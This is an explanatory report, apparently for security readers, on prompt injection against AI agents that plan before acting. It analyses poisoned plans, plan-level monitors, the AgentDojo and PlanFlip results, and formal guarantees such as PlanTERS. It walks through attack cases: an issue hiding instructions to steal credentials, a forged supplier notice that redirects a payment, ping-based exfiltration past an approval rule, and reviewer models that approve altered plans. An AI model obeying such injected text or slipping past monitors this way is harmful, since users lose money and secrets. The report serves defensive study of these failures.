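# Poisoned plans in AI agents: how injected content reaches the planner and passes plan-level enforcement

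## Background: agents, prompt injection and checking actions against a plan

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, such as an email client, a web browser or a bank's payment interface, so it can act on a user's requests as well as answer them. In prompt injection, the characteristic attack on agents, someone puts instructions into text the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. No known method of training or prompting makes a model reliably ignore such instructions, so many designers use ordinary program code to decide which actions to allow. Commonly, the model first writes a plan of the actions it will take, and the code then allows only actions that match the plan. But if the model reads and follows injected instructions while writing the plan, the malicious action becomes part of the plan (a poisoned plan), and the code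 allows it.

### How a tool-using agent works

A tool is a function that the developer makes available to the model. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, for instance `calendar.read(today)`. The model only writes the call. Surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into six steps. The agent first receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may then fetch documents from a knowledge base, and it may reason in writing about what to do. Next, it generates a tool call, the environment executes the call, and the result, or observation, returns to the model. The cycle then resumes at the document-fetching step.

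All of this accumulates in the context, the single running text from which the model works. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced agents that alternate between thinking and acting, defines the context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action. The agent chooses its next action aₜ based on cₜ, so a web page it read at step 2 can still influence what it does at step 20. The context usually also holds the tool descriptions, which give the names, explanations and argument formats that the model needs to pick a tool. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that an attacker who supplies a tool can use its description to steer the model before any tool has run.

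One text therefore mixes the words of the developer, the user, the tools' authors and any stranger whose email a tool returned. Wang and colleagues class the prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted. Knowledge bases fall in between, since most research assumes they are safe but some attacks arrive through them. In this report, untrusted content means anything an attacker may have written, including third-party tool descriptions.

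*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack on a coding agent could work. A developer gives the agent access to a project and asks it to summarize recent GitHub issues (public bug reports and requests) and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's version history. The agent has the developer's privileges, so each step runs as an ordinary local action, and every tool call in the logs looks legitimate.

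### Why the model obeys the wrong text

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison people with a background in web security tend to make between the two is misleading. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. This has a proper cure, parameterized queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never interprets the data as a command, whatever it contains. The same cure can't be applied to a language model, because the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both instructions and data.

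Developers label the parts of the context with role tags, which mark each passage as system prompt, user message or tool output. Models are trained to use tool output as information but not to obey it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models register these labels. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag. In one model, style overrode the tag, and the classifier assigned the text an average probability of 87.6 percent of being user text and 9.3 percent of being tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time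 where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. Both results fit the explanation that a command in a web page gains a user's authority by sounding like a user, though the second is only a correlation.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in the user's input, typically because the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its developer's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that a third party plants in content the model is likely to retrieve, which makes the user the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. Without any access to the system, a candidate can add hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

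The two can be hard to separate in practice. Greshake and colleagues describe users who copy text containing a hidden prompt from an attacker's website and paste it into their own request. This matters because most defenses that work from a plan treat the user's request as trusted. Girrens and Wang state that assumption explicitly and exclude attacks from the user's prompt.

Models have become harder to hijack, though none is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers at the AI security company Gray Swan AI, at Meta and elsewhere, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5 percent success rate is a risk if the attacker can send a few thousand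 emails.

### Deciding step by step, or planning first

A ReAct-style agent chooses one action at a time, reading each result before it chooses the next call. This lets it handle surprises and follow up on what it finds. It also means that after the agent first reads untrusted content, it makes every later choice with the attacker's text in its context.

In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner, usually a language model, turns the request into a list or program of actions, and an executor carries them out by calling the tools. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, states that this ought to stop injection because the agent generates its entire plan before it takes in any external data and does not change the plan afterwards. The attacker's text therefore arrives after the actions have been chosen.

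Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate this with the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that sends an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a calendar entry, the executor reads them but cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the address is already in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues liken this to control flow integrity, the software security term for keeping a program on the paths its author laid down.

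The argument is sound if the planner has read nothing that an attacker wrote. But in the systems that Chen and colleagues survey, the planner interprets the request together with retrieved content, earlier memory, tool descriptions and observations from the run so far, so an attacker's text can reach it before the first planned call. Some designs meet the condition by isolating the planner so that it never receives raw untrusted content.

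### Control flow and data flow

Control flow is which actions run and in what order, and data flow is which values those actions receive. An attacker can target either, but a fixed plan protects control flow much better than data flow.

In an example adapted from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a supplier called Acme. The plan is to read the invoice and then transfer the amount due to the account it names. In a control-flow attack, the invoice contains a sentence telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, and the agent takes an action the user didn't ask for. In a data-flow attack, the invoice lists the attacker's account number. The agent reads the invoice and makes one transfer, as planned, but the money goes to the attacker.

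Checking the actions against the plan catches the stray email but misses the transfer. As Girrens and Wang observe, the data-flow attack needs no malicious instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in data would not help either. The calendar example has the same gap, where the injected entry cannot redirect the email but can change the body that John Doe receives.

### The monitor

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defenses with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Enforcement moved into code because of results like these for defenses that rely heavily on a model's own resistance.

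A monitor is a program outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model the way an operating system treats any program, as a component that could do anything and needs permission to act. Under this approach, every call must pass through the monitor (security engineers call this complete mediation), and external content must not be able to widen the agent's permissions.

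*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, then reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. The model may well follow the instruction and issue the call. But a monitor withdrew the fetch tool when the agent read the email, so it denies the call. This keeps the account number from being sent without relying on the model to refuse the instruction.

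A monitor cannot correct flaws in the rules it enforces. The position paper describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`. A prompt hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out inside the domain lookup that `ping` performs. More generally, the paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted. When the policy is a plan that a model wrote, a poisoned plan exploits this gap between the policy and the user's intent.

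Strict rules can also block legitimate tasks. If Alice had wanted the agent to send a reply after reading the email, a rule that withdrew the sending tool would have blocked her task. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, so anyone assessing a defense has to count completed tasks as well as stopped attacks.

### AgentDojo and the common measures

Most studies in this field use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) for that counting. This benchmark simulates applications filled with dummy data and has 97 user tasks in four suites. Each suite also includes goals for an attacker, whose text is placed in content the agent will read, such as emails or web pages.

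| Suite | User tasks | Injected goals | Example of a user task | Example of an injected goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website | Send Alice a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
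| Banking | 16 | 9 | Pay the bill in a named file | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The first version had 629 security cases, one for each pairing of a user task with an injected goal from the same suite. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, and the whole increase is in Workspace, which grew from 240 pairs to 560. Ordinary code checks whether the user task and the injected goal were each achieved, mainly by inspecting the state of the simulated applications after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

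Three measures recur. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share it completes with an injection in place. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The last two need not add up to 100 percent, because an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's, or neither. The definition of utility under attack varies slightly. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the user's task succeeds without adversarial side effects, whereas *SecOPD* counts any run in which the user's task succeeds, so the same run can count toward both utility under attack and attack success rate.

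A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence of security than it once was, because the benchmark's standard attack is a fixed message saying that the malicious task must come first, and newer models mostly ignore it. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates its own attacks, reports that the fixed attack succeeds less than 10 percent of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defense. An injection filter reduced that rate to zero but also lowered utility from 89.5 percent to 54.4 percent. AutoDojo's attacks still got past the filter 8.2 percent of the time, more often than the fixed attack had succeeded without the filter.

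Test results depend on the tasks as much as on the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17 percent of their cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's, so a check on which tools run could not tell the two apart. Other tasks, called data-dependent, cannot be planned in advance because the correct actions depend on untrusted content that the agent has not yet read, as when a user says to do whatever an email asks. Wang and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for concentrating on tasks that the prompt fully specifies, which makes defenses that shut out untrusted content look better than they are. Attacks also succeed more often when requests are open-ended. On the Banking suite, with Gemini 2.5 Flash undefended, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the user had specified the task fully and 66.7 percent when the user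 had left the choice of action open.

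## What plan-level enforcement checks and what it takes for granted

Plan-level enforcement allows an action only if it matches an approved plan or a policy generated for the task. It can hold an agent strictly to its plan, but it assumes the plan is what the user wanted.

### From a request to an allowed call

The planner writes a plan, π = P(g, c), from the user's request g and the rest of its context c. In some systems, the plan takes effect only after the user approves it. In others, software must first compile it into a policy, a set of rules about which tools may run with which arguments. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an agent architecture that separates these stages, so a plan authorizes nothing until the system has attached policy and authority decisions to it.

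The executor then proposes calls one at a time and the monitor compares each with the plan. If A(π) is the set of calls that the plan allows, the monitor's rule is:

allow call a if and only if a ∈ A(π)

A plan can leave an argument open, such as an amount that the executor will read from an invoice. A(π) then contains one call for every value the plan permits for that argument. A stricter monitor also tracks the agent's position in the plan, so step 3 cannot run before step 2.

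The monitor establishes that execution matches the plan, meaning that every call that ran was in A(π). This holds for any plan, provided that every call passes through the monitor and nobody can alter the plan after approval. The monitor cannot establish that the plan matches the user's intent, because its rule depends only on π and a, not on the request or the planner's context.

People who measure whether agents follow their plans also separate that question from whether the plans are good. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instructs evaluators in its scoring rubric to judge only adherence, and notes that an agent may follow a poor plan faithfully.

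Testing the second claim takes much more information. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) judges an action against the user's prompt, the history so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the list of authenticated sources and a record of which sources may access which. The action is secure if the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorized, the action serves that objective, the instructions behind it came from an authenticated source, and information flows respect permissions. Checking the source of the instructions requires knowing which inputs led the model to act. The paper models this knowledge as an oracle, an idealized function, because developers can't read it from a running model and have to infer it. A plan check replaces all of this with a lookup, which is fast and exact but carries over any errors or malicious content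 in the plan.

### An invented example: the Acme invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay this month's Acme invoice and email me a confirmation". Before planning, the system searches the user's files for anything about Acme and puts the results in the planner's context. In the clean run, it finds only the supplier record, which gives a bank account ending in 4417. In the poisoned run, it also finds an email that an attacker sent the week before, disguised as a notice from Acme's finance department. According to the email, Acme has changed banks and its new account ends in 9082. The planner treats the newer message as an update.

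| Step | Plan from clean context | Plan from context with the forged notice | Monitor's decision, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read this month's Acme invoice | Read this month's Acme invoice | Allow |
| 2 | Transfer the amount due to account 4417 | Transfer the amount due to account 9082 | Allow |
| 3 | Email a confirmation to the user | Email a confirmation to the user | Allow |

In both runs, the executor makes three calls, the monitor allows all of them, and the user receives an email confirming the payment. An auditor can't judge the plan by counting denials, because an executor that follows its plan triggers none, whatever the plan contains.

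The monitor can also help the attacker. If the genuine invoice prints Acme's real account number, the executor might detect the mismatch in the poisoned run and try to pay 4417. The monitor would block that call because it allows payment only to the account number the planner wrote down. In the clean run, the same rule would have blocked a payment to 9082.

In the earlier attack, the invoice listed the attacker's account and the plan was to pay whatever account the invoice named. Writing the account number into the plan would have stopped that attack but not this one, because the attacker's text arrived before the planner wrote the number. Like the altered invoice, the forged notice contains a false statement about where Acme banks and no instruction to the agent.

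A forged notice can also change control flow. If the attacker also wrote that Acme needs a recent bank statement to verify each customer, the planner might add a fourth step that emails the user's statements to the attacker, and the monitor would allow that step too.

### Guarantees that begin with the policy

Designers of enforcement systems generally acknowledge this limit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE, whose policies are rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks an email to an external recipient if the email carries sensitive data and untrusted input influenced it. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results that records which events may have depended on which, and checks the policy against that graph before an action runs.

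The resulting guarantee is that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts supplied to the policy describe events accurately. In their threat model, Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy faithfully represents the user's intended behavior, and they exclude from the guarantee any unsafe action the policy permits.

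Palumbo and colleagues treat writing a correct policy as a separate responsibility. Users can write the Datalog rules themselves or have a language model translate them from ordinary English, but there is no formal guarantee that the translation is correct. The model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the source text does not support. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule traces back to a requirement. These checks help catch translation errors, but they would not help if an attacker had written part of the source text, because a malicious rule would then be a faithful translation of it.

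A good policy is still worth enforcing. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, starting with agents whose only defense was a prompt that repeated the user's request. Adding a FORGE policy that tracks where information came from reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 percent to 0.9 percent, but it also reduced utility from 83.7 percent to 62.5 percent.

Before execution, *Soteria* (2026) also checks the plan itself by trying to prove that any run following it will satisfy a set of specifications. Whether or not the proof is complete, a monitor then checks every call against those specifications and blocks any call that would violate one. The guarantee again depends on what a person or model supplied, in this case the specifications. In the Acme example, a transfer to 9082 satisfies a specification that requires a valid account and an amount equal to the invoice total. Blocking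 it would require a specification that names Acme's real account, and that number would have to come from a source other than the misled planner.

### PlanTERS: comparing an agent with one that never obeys

PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), a mathematical framework that Dongol published in November 2026, gives the most exact statement of what enforcement assumes. It assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. After that, it assumes the worst case, in which the attacker writes the emails and web pages the agent reads and decides which of them the model treats as instructions and when the model obeys them.

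Noninterference, a traditional standard, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. Dongol considers this too strict for useful agents, many of which disclose private data by design. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its owner is free. PlanTERS instead compares the deployed agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The deployed agent is relatively secure if all its leaks also occur in the reference agent.

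A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but sees different results because the user's secrets differ. For every leak in the deployed agent, the attacker must also be able to tell apart two runs of the reference agent with the same two sets of secrets, though this may require a different email.

One of Dongol's examples relies on that last allowance. Alice authorizes her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email tells the agent to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the agent does so. The agent still counts as relatively secure, since the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the injection also extracts a password reset code, the agent fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

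The main positive result is the fence theorem. A fence is a monitor rule that revokes, at the first read of untrusted content, every tool that an injection could call. Withdrawing the fetch tool when the agent opened Alice's email, as in the example given earlier, was a fence. The theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan, however the attacker makes the model behave, under these conditions:

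- No trusted input gives the revoked tools back.
- Each injection makes the model issue a single call, rather than run a whole program of its own.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages it receives, but not their timing, and cannot see denied calls.
- The run ends. For runs that may never end, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections forever.

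The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the deployed agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently denies it, so nothing visible to the attacker changes and the reference agent can wait. On every other step the two agents do the same thing. Dongol checked the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Three small agents illustrate why a restriction must be in place before untrusted content arrives. In each, the plan itself imposes the restriction by calling a `Lock` tool that disables sending for the rest of the run.

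- *Late Fence* reads the attacker's email, then a secret, then locks. An injected call can send the secret before the lock.
- *Middle Fence* reads the email, locks, then reads the secret. The secret is safe, but an injection that acts before the lock can send private data already in the agent's memory.
- *Early Fence* locks before it reads the email. An injected call has no gap in which to send anything.

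In the poisoned Acme run, the first untrusted read happens while the planner is still working. Starting the plan with `Lock` is too late, because the forged notice has already shaped the plan. Comparing the deployed agent with a reference agent would not expose the problem either, because both run the same plan. If that plan emails the user's bank statements to the attacker, the reference agent emails them too, so the comparison shows no extra leak.

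The Dongol paper lists an untrusted planner, poisoned tools and the planner's correctness as outside its guarantee. Its theorems also assume that the attacker cannot write to any source the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders violates that assumption, and retrieval that carries memory between sessions also breaks the theorems' assumptions. Agents that choose every call as they go are out of scope too, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with.

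PlanTERS helps somewhat with reviewing the plan separately. Any upper limit on what the reference agent discloses also applies to a relatively secure deployed agent. A reviewer can therefore work out what the plan itself discloses without considering injections during execution. For example, a plan that makes no outgoing calls discloses nothing to an attacker who sees only those calls.

### Payments, deletions and other effects

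PlanTERS concerns leaks, but an attacker can steal money without learning any secret. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to an agent's effects, such as payments, messages and deletions. Under relative integrity, for every run that an attacker can influence, the reference agent must have a possible run with the same sequence of trusted inputs and effects. As with leaks, the reference agent may read different untrusted content in that run.

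The paper's example is a request to "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email". If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead of Bob and the agent obeys, the result satisfies relative integrity. If the instruction is to pay Mallory £1,000 in addition to paying Bob, obeying it violates relative integrity, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. An injection that makes the agent delete Bob's email also violates it, because the reference agent never does that for this task.

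Relative integrity allows the changed payee because it measures what an injection adds, and this one gives the attacker nothing new. An attacker who writes the invoice can put Mallory's name in the payee field and get the same payment without any injection. The user loses the money either way, because the plan to pay whoever the invoice names was already unsafe.

One of Dongol's case studies models an AgentDojo banking task in which a bill contains an instruction to send the attacker a fixed sum in addition to paying the bill. The agent passes the leak test because the transfer reveals nothing beyond what the attacker wrote, but it fails relative integrity because it makes two payments where the plan has one. The fence theorem extends to relative integrity, so revoking the payment tool when the agent reads the bill prevents the attacker's payment, but it also prevents the agent from paying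 the bill. Restricting payments to a list of the user's known billers lets the agent pay the bill and blocks the transfer to the attacker, though it would not stop an injection that makes the agent pay a listed biller twice.

This test also doesn't catch mistakes in the plan. Dongol describes an agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice says. The agent passes relative integrity because its behavior does not depend on the attacker's content, and the paper classes the fault as a bug rather than a vulnerability. The test does not treat an attack as a violation if it works equally well on the reference agent. The remedy is to fix the reference, for example by correcting the plan. The poisoned Acme plan would also pass, because it pays 9082 regardless of what the executor later reads.

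### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe the failure. The compiler has permission to update the system's billing file, but ordinary users do not. A user names the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrites it. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to that file, and the check succeeds. The compiler has authority from both the user and the system, and the check does not establish which it is using.

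*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem in which content from a tool gains the human user's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

*Silent Egress* (2026) points out that in the traditional problem, as with the compiler, it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, whereas with a language model it is unclear what the user intended. This makes capabilities, the traditional remedy that Hardy's subtitle points to, less effective. A capability is a permission that a program must present for a specific resource, instead of relying on everything it is generally allowed to do. With capabilities, the compiler would have needed the user's own permission to write to the billing file, which the user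 did not have. But the Acme user does have permission to make payments, and paying the invoice requires it.

Surapani and colleagues propose that each tool call should depend on two records: who delegated authority to whom, and where the content behind the call came from. An approved plan is a rough version of the first record and usually omits the second. The poisoned Acme plan correctly shows that the user asked for a payment, but not that the account number came from a stranger's email.

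*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) looks for the same weakness in three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but none checks whether a call's argument values are authorized. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, denied the same call because the account was not on a list written by the operator. It also denied all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each denial.

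ScopeGate works only if no part of its policy comes from a model, even indirectly or in advance. Mellafe Zuvic calls a design in which the model sets its own permissions "circular", since the injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the permissions. Plan-level enforcement is circular in the same way whenever the planner reads untrusted content. An operator's list of payees would have stopped the Acme theft, but a person would have to update the list whenever a supplier actually changed banks.

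### Poisoned, mistaken and over-permissive plans

A monitor will also enforce a bad plan that no attacker influenced. The planner might choose last month's Acme invoice, or pay the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. *Intent Contracts* (2026) tested a design in which the planner has no tools. It writes a short contract stating the goal of each step, and a trusted model then writes the tool call. The contracts made the system easy to audit because they named all 56 objects the agent changed. But the trusted model could not check whether the planner had picked the right objects, and when the user's request was ambiguous it sometimes changed the wrong ones. The design led to as many unauthorized actions as using an ordinary reviewer that could not see the planner's reasoning. Showing that reviewer the planner's stated intent reduced the count from 10 of 96 to 2 of 96. The experiment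 used one planner and one small model, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

Unlike a poisoned plan, an over-permissive plan includes the right actions, but it also allows others, such as a transfer to any account when the task needs only one. An attacker can exploit these extra permissions through content that the executor reads, without reaching the planner. Tightening the plan helps with this but not with poisoning, since the poisoned Acme plan already allows only one transfer to one named account.

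A plan is poisoned when an attacker's text caused one or more of its steps. If the planner ran again without that text, an honest mistake would probably recur, while a poisoned step would disappear. This comparison is hard to make in practice because someone has to know which text to remove, and the plan gives little indication. A wrong account number looks the same whether the planner miscopied it or took it from a forgery. Developers who review coding agents' plans face a related difficulty. *Waypoint* (2026) found through interviews that a plan's validity depends on inputs the plan does not expose, and one blind spot that came up was "whether the right context was set". A second model may also fail to detect the poisoning. In *PlanFlip* (2026), a critic built on the same model as the planner reported poisoned plans as aligned.

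The cause also affects how much harm to expect. Honest mistakes are scattered, and most benefit nobody in particular. An attacker chooses the error and can send the same forged notice to every Acme customer, so a failure rate that would be tolerable for honest mistakes may be far too high for poisoning.

PlanTERS suggests a way to make the distinction more exact by running its comparison a stage earlier, on the planner. The comparison would use a reference planner that reads the same context but never obeys instructions in it. This would catch a forged notice that orders an extra email, but it could easily miss the changed bank account, because a planner that treats the notice only as information may still believe it. Catching both would require a reference planner that never received the notice.

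## Injected text in the planner's context, and reviewers that approve the result

A common precaution against bad plans is to have a second model review them. *PlanFlip*, published in July 2026, attacks planners by adding text to their context before they plan, and records whether a reviewer running on the same model objects. It concludes that more capable models are easier to mislead, that a reviewer that shares the planner's model can't detect the altered plan, and that the remedy is to bring in a different model. Its data show planners changing their plans in response to injected text while the reviewer approves, but they support the three conclusions much less well, partly because the study counts an attack as successful even when the reviewer catches it.

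### The pipeline and the four attacks

The tested system adds a critic to the usual planner and executor. All three run on the same language model, and the tools are simulated. The critic reads the goal, the plan and the executor's output for each step. It returns a verdict (aligned, drifted or unsafe) and a score for how far the plan has strayed from the goal.

The attacker cannot change the user's goal or the model. All they can do is add a passage to the planner's context before it plans, as they might through a retrieved document, a tool result or a web page. *PlanFlip* uses four kinds of passage:

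- Goal substitution misreports what the user wants.
- Priority inversion adds a step that supposedly has to come first.
- Context pollution supplies false facts about the task.
- Role confusion tells the planner that it is a different kind of agent, working under different rules.

The injected texts read like routine output from other software, and none openly orders the model to disregard its instructions. But the study puts them in the planner's user message, so they carry the tag that normally marks the user's own words. An agent that labels retrieved documents as tool output might be less affected by them, although Ye and colleagues found that models do not reliably act on such labels.

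One injected passage can change every step of a plan because the planner writes all the steps from the same context. A false premise in that context can shape each step directly, and it can also carry over from earlier steps as the planner builds on them. *PlanFlip* calls this cascade amplification. In a plan of n steps, an injection that corrupts a single tool call changes at most 1/n of the plan, whereas one that reaches the planner can change all of it. The 1/n limit applies only to agents that set their plans in advance, because ReAct-style agents choose every later action with the poisoned result in context. If the system saves a poisoned plan for reuse, the change can also outlast the task.

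An attacker may not want to change many steps. In the Acme example, the forged notice changed one of the three steps, and the attacker got the whole payment.

### What the study counts as success

*PlanFlip* reports four measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the critic's verdict was drifted or unsafe.
- Stealth is the share of attacked runs that the critic called aligned.
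- The goal deviation score is the average of the critic's scores.
- StepShift compares the attacked plan with a clean one. It is the number of steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one plan into the other, divided by the length of the longer plan. Identical plans score 0, and plans with no steps in common score 1.

Attack success rate here therefore doesn't measure whether the attacker achieved their goal, as it usually does. None of the four measures shows whether the attacker's step entered the plan or whether the executor carried it out. The paper formally defines the attacker's aim as moving the plan as far as possible while the critic still answers "aligned", and by that definition its attack success rate counts the attacks that failed.

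Because each attacked run gets one verdict, attack success and stealth always add up to 100 percent, yet the paper describes runs that score high on both as the most dangerous kind and places GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus among them. Another experiment removes the critic and counts every attack as a success because nothing stops the plan. With the critic restored, GPT-4o's attack success rate falls from 100 percent to 4 percent, and the paper credits the critic with filtering out attacks. But the 4 percent is the share of attacked plans that the critic flagged, and it passed the other 96 percent.

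### Results on nine models

The study ran 3,479 episodes in four scenarios: writing a financial report, answering a medical question, helping with code and planning a trip. Each combination of model and attack had about 56 episodes. The table averages the published results over attacks and scenarios for six of the nine models.

| Model | Flagged by critic, attacked | Flagged by critic, no attack | StepShift, attacked | StepShift, no attack |
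|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Plus | 57% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The critic flagged roughly 40 percent of attacked runs for the other three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok-3 and o1). On GPT-5, it objected most often to goal substitution, at 90 percent, and least often to false facts, at 40 percent.

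GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B are the worrying cases because their plans changed a great deal under attack and their critics approved nearly all of them. *PlanFlip* calls this the correlated-agent blind spot and argues that it arises because the planner and critic share a model, so whatever misleads the planner also misleads the critic.

Some of the change is ordinary variation. The planner samples its words with some randomness, so two clean runs rarely give identical plans. The paper's main results leave this out, but its appendix reports StepShift for runs without an attack. StepShift without an attack is a bit less than half of its value under attack for GPT-4o, and well over half for GPT-5. In the medical scenario, GPT-4o's plans changed no more under role confusion (0.39) than with no attack (0.40). Llama-3.3-70B's plans changed far more than chance would explain.

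The critics also raised false alarms. GPT-5's critic flagged 52 percent of clean travel plans and 18 percent of clean plans overall. Subtracting that 18 percent from GPT-5's 68 percent rate under attack leaves an increase of about 50 points, compared with 57 for Qwen-Plus. The travel results also undercut the paper's claim that concrete tasks are safer than abstract ones. The paper bases this claim on Qwen-Plus, for which it reports that travel planning was the most robust scenario, but GPT-5's critic flagged at least 90 percent of travel runs under every attack.

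DeepSeek-R1's perfect record is hard to interpret because its StepShift is also zero in the clean runs of all four scenarios, which is true of no other model. R1 may have written the same plan every time, but a software fault that recorded an empty plan on each run could produce the same zeros. The paper attributes the record to R1's habit of reasoning in writing before it answers. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for o1, the other reasoning model, whose critic flagged every priority-inversion run in two of the four scenarios.

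### Whether the approved plans were really worse

To check whether the unflagged changes mattered, *PlanFlip* had two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, score how well the plans in 200 runs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B served the user's goal. Clean plans scored a perfect 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B. The two judges' scores were closely correlated (0.94).

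This is the study's best evidence. The clean plans also varied and still scored 1.00, so ordinary variation would not lower the scores. But the averages don't show what went wrong. A score of 0.80 could mean that one plan in five abandoned the goal or that every plan included a needless step, and neither would show that the attacker gained anything.

The paper says that neither judge shares a model with the attacked systems, but one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was also one of the two attacked models, which makes the check less independent. The Llama judge's results also count against the paper's theory that a reviewer approves poisoned plans because it shares a model with the attacked system, since this judge marked down the Llama plans much as DeepSeek did. The Llama critic and the Llama judge were the same model with different instructions and inputs. The critic also read the executor's outputs,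 while the judge saw only the goal and the plan. Those differences may matter more than the shared model.

### Is a reviewer on the same model blind?

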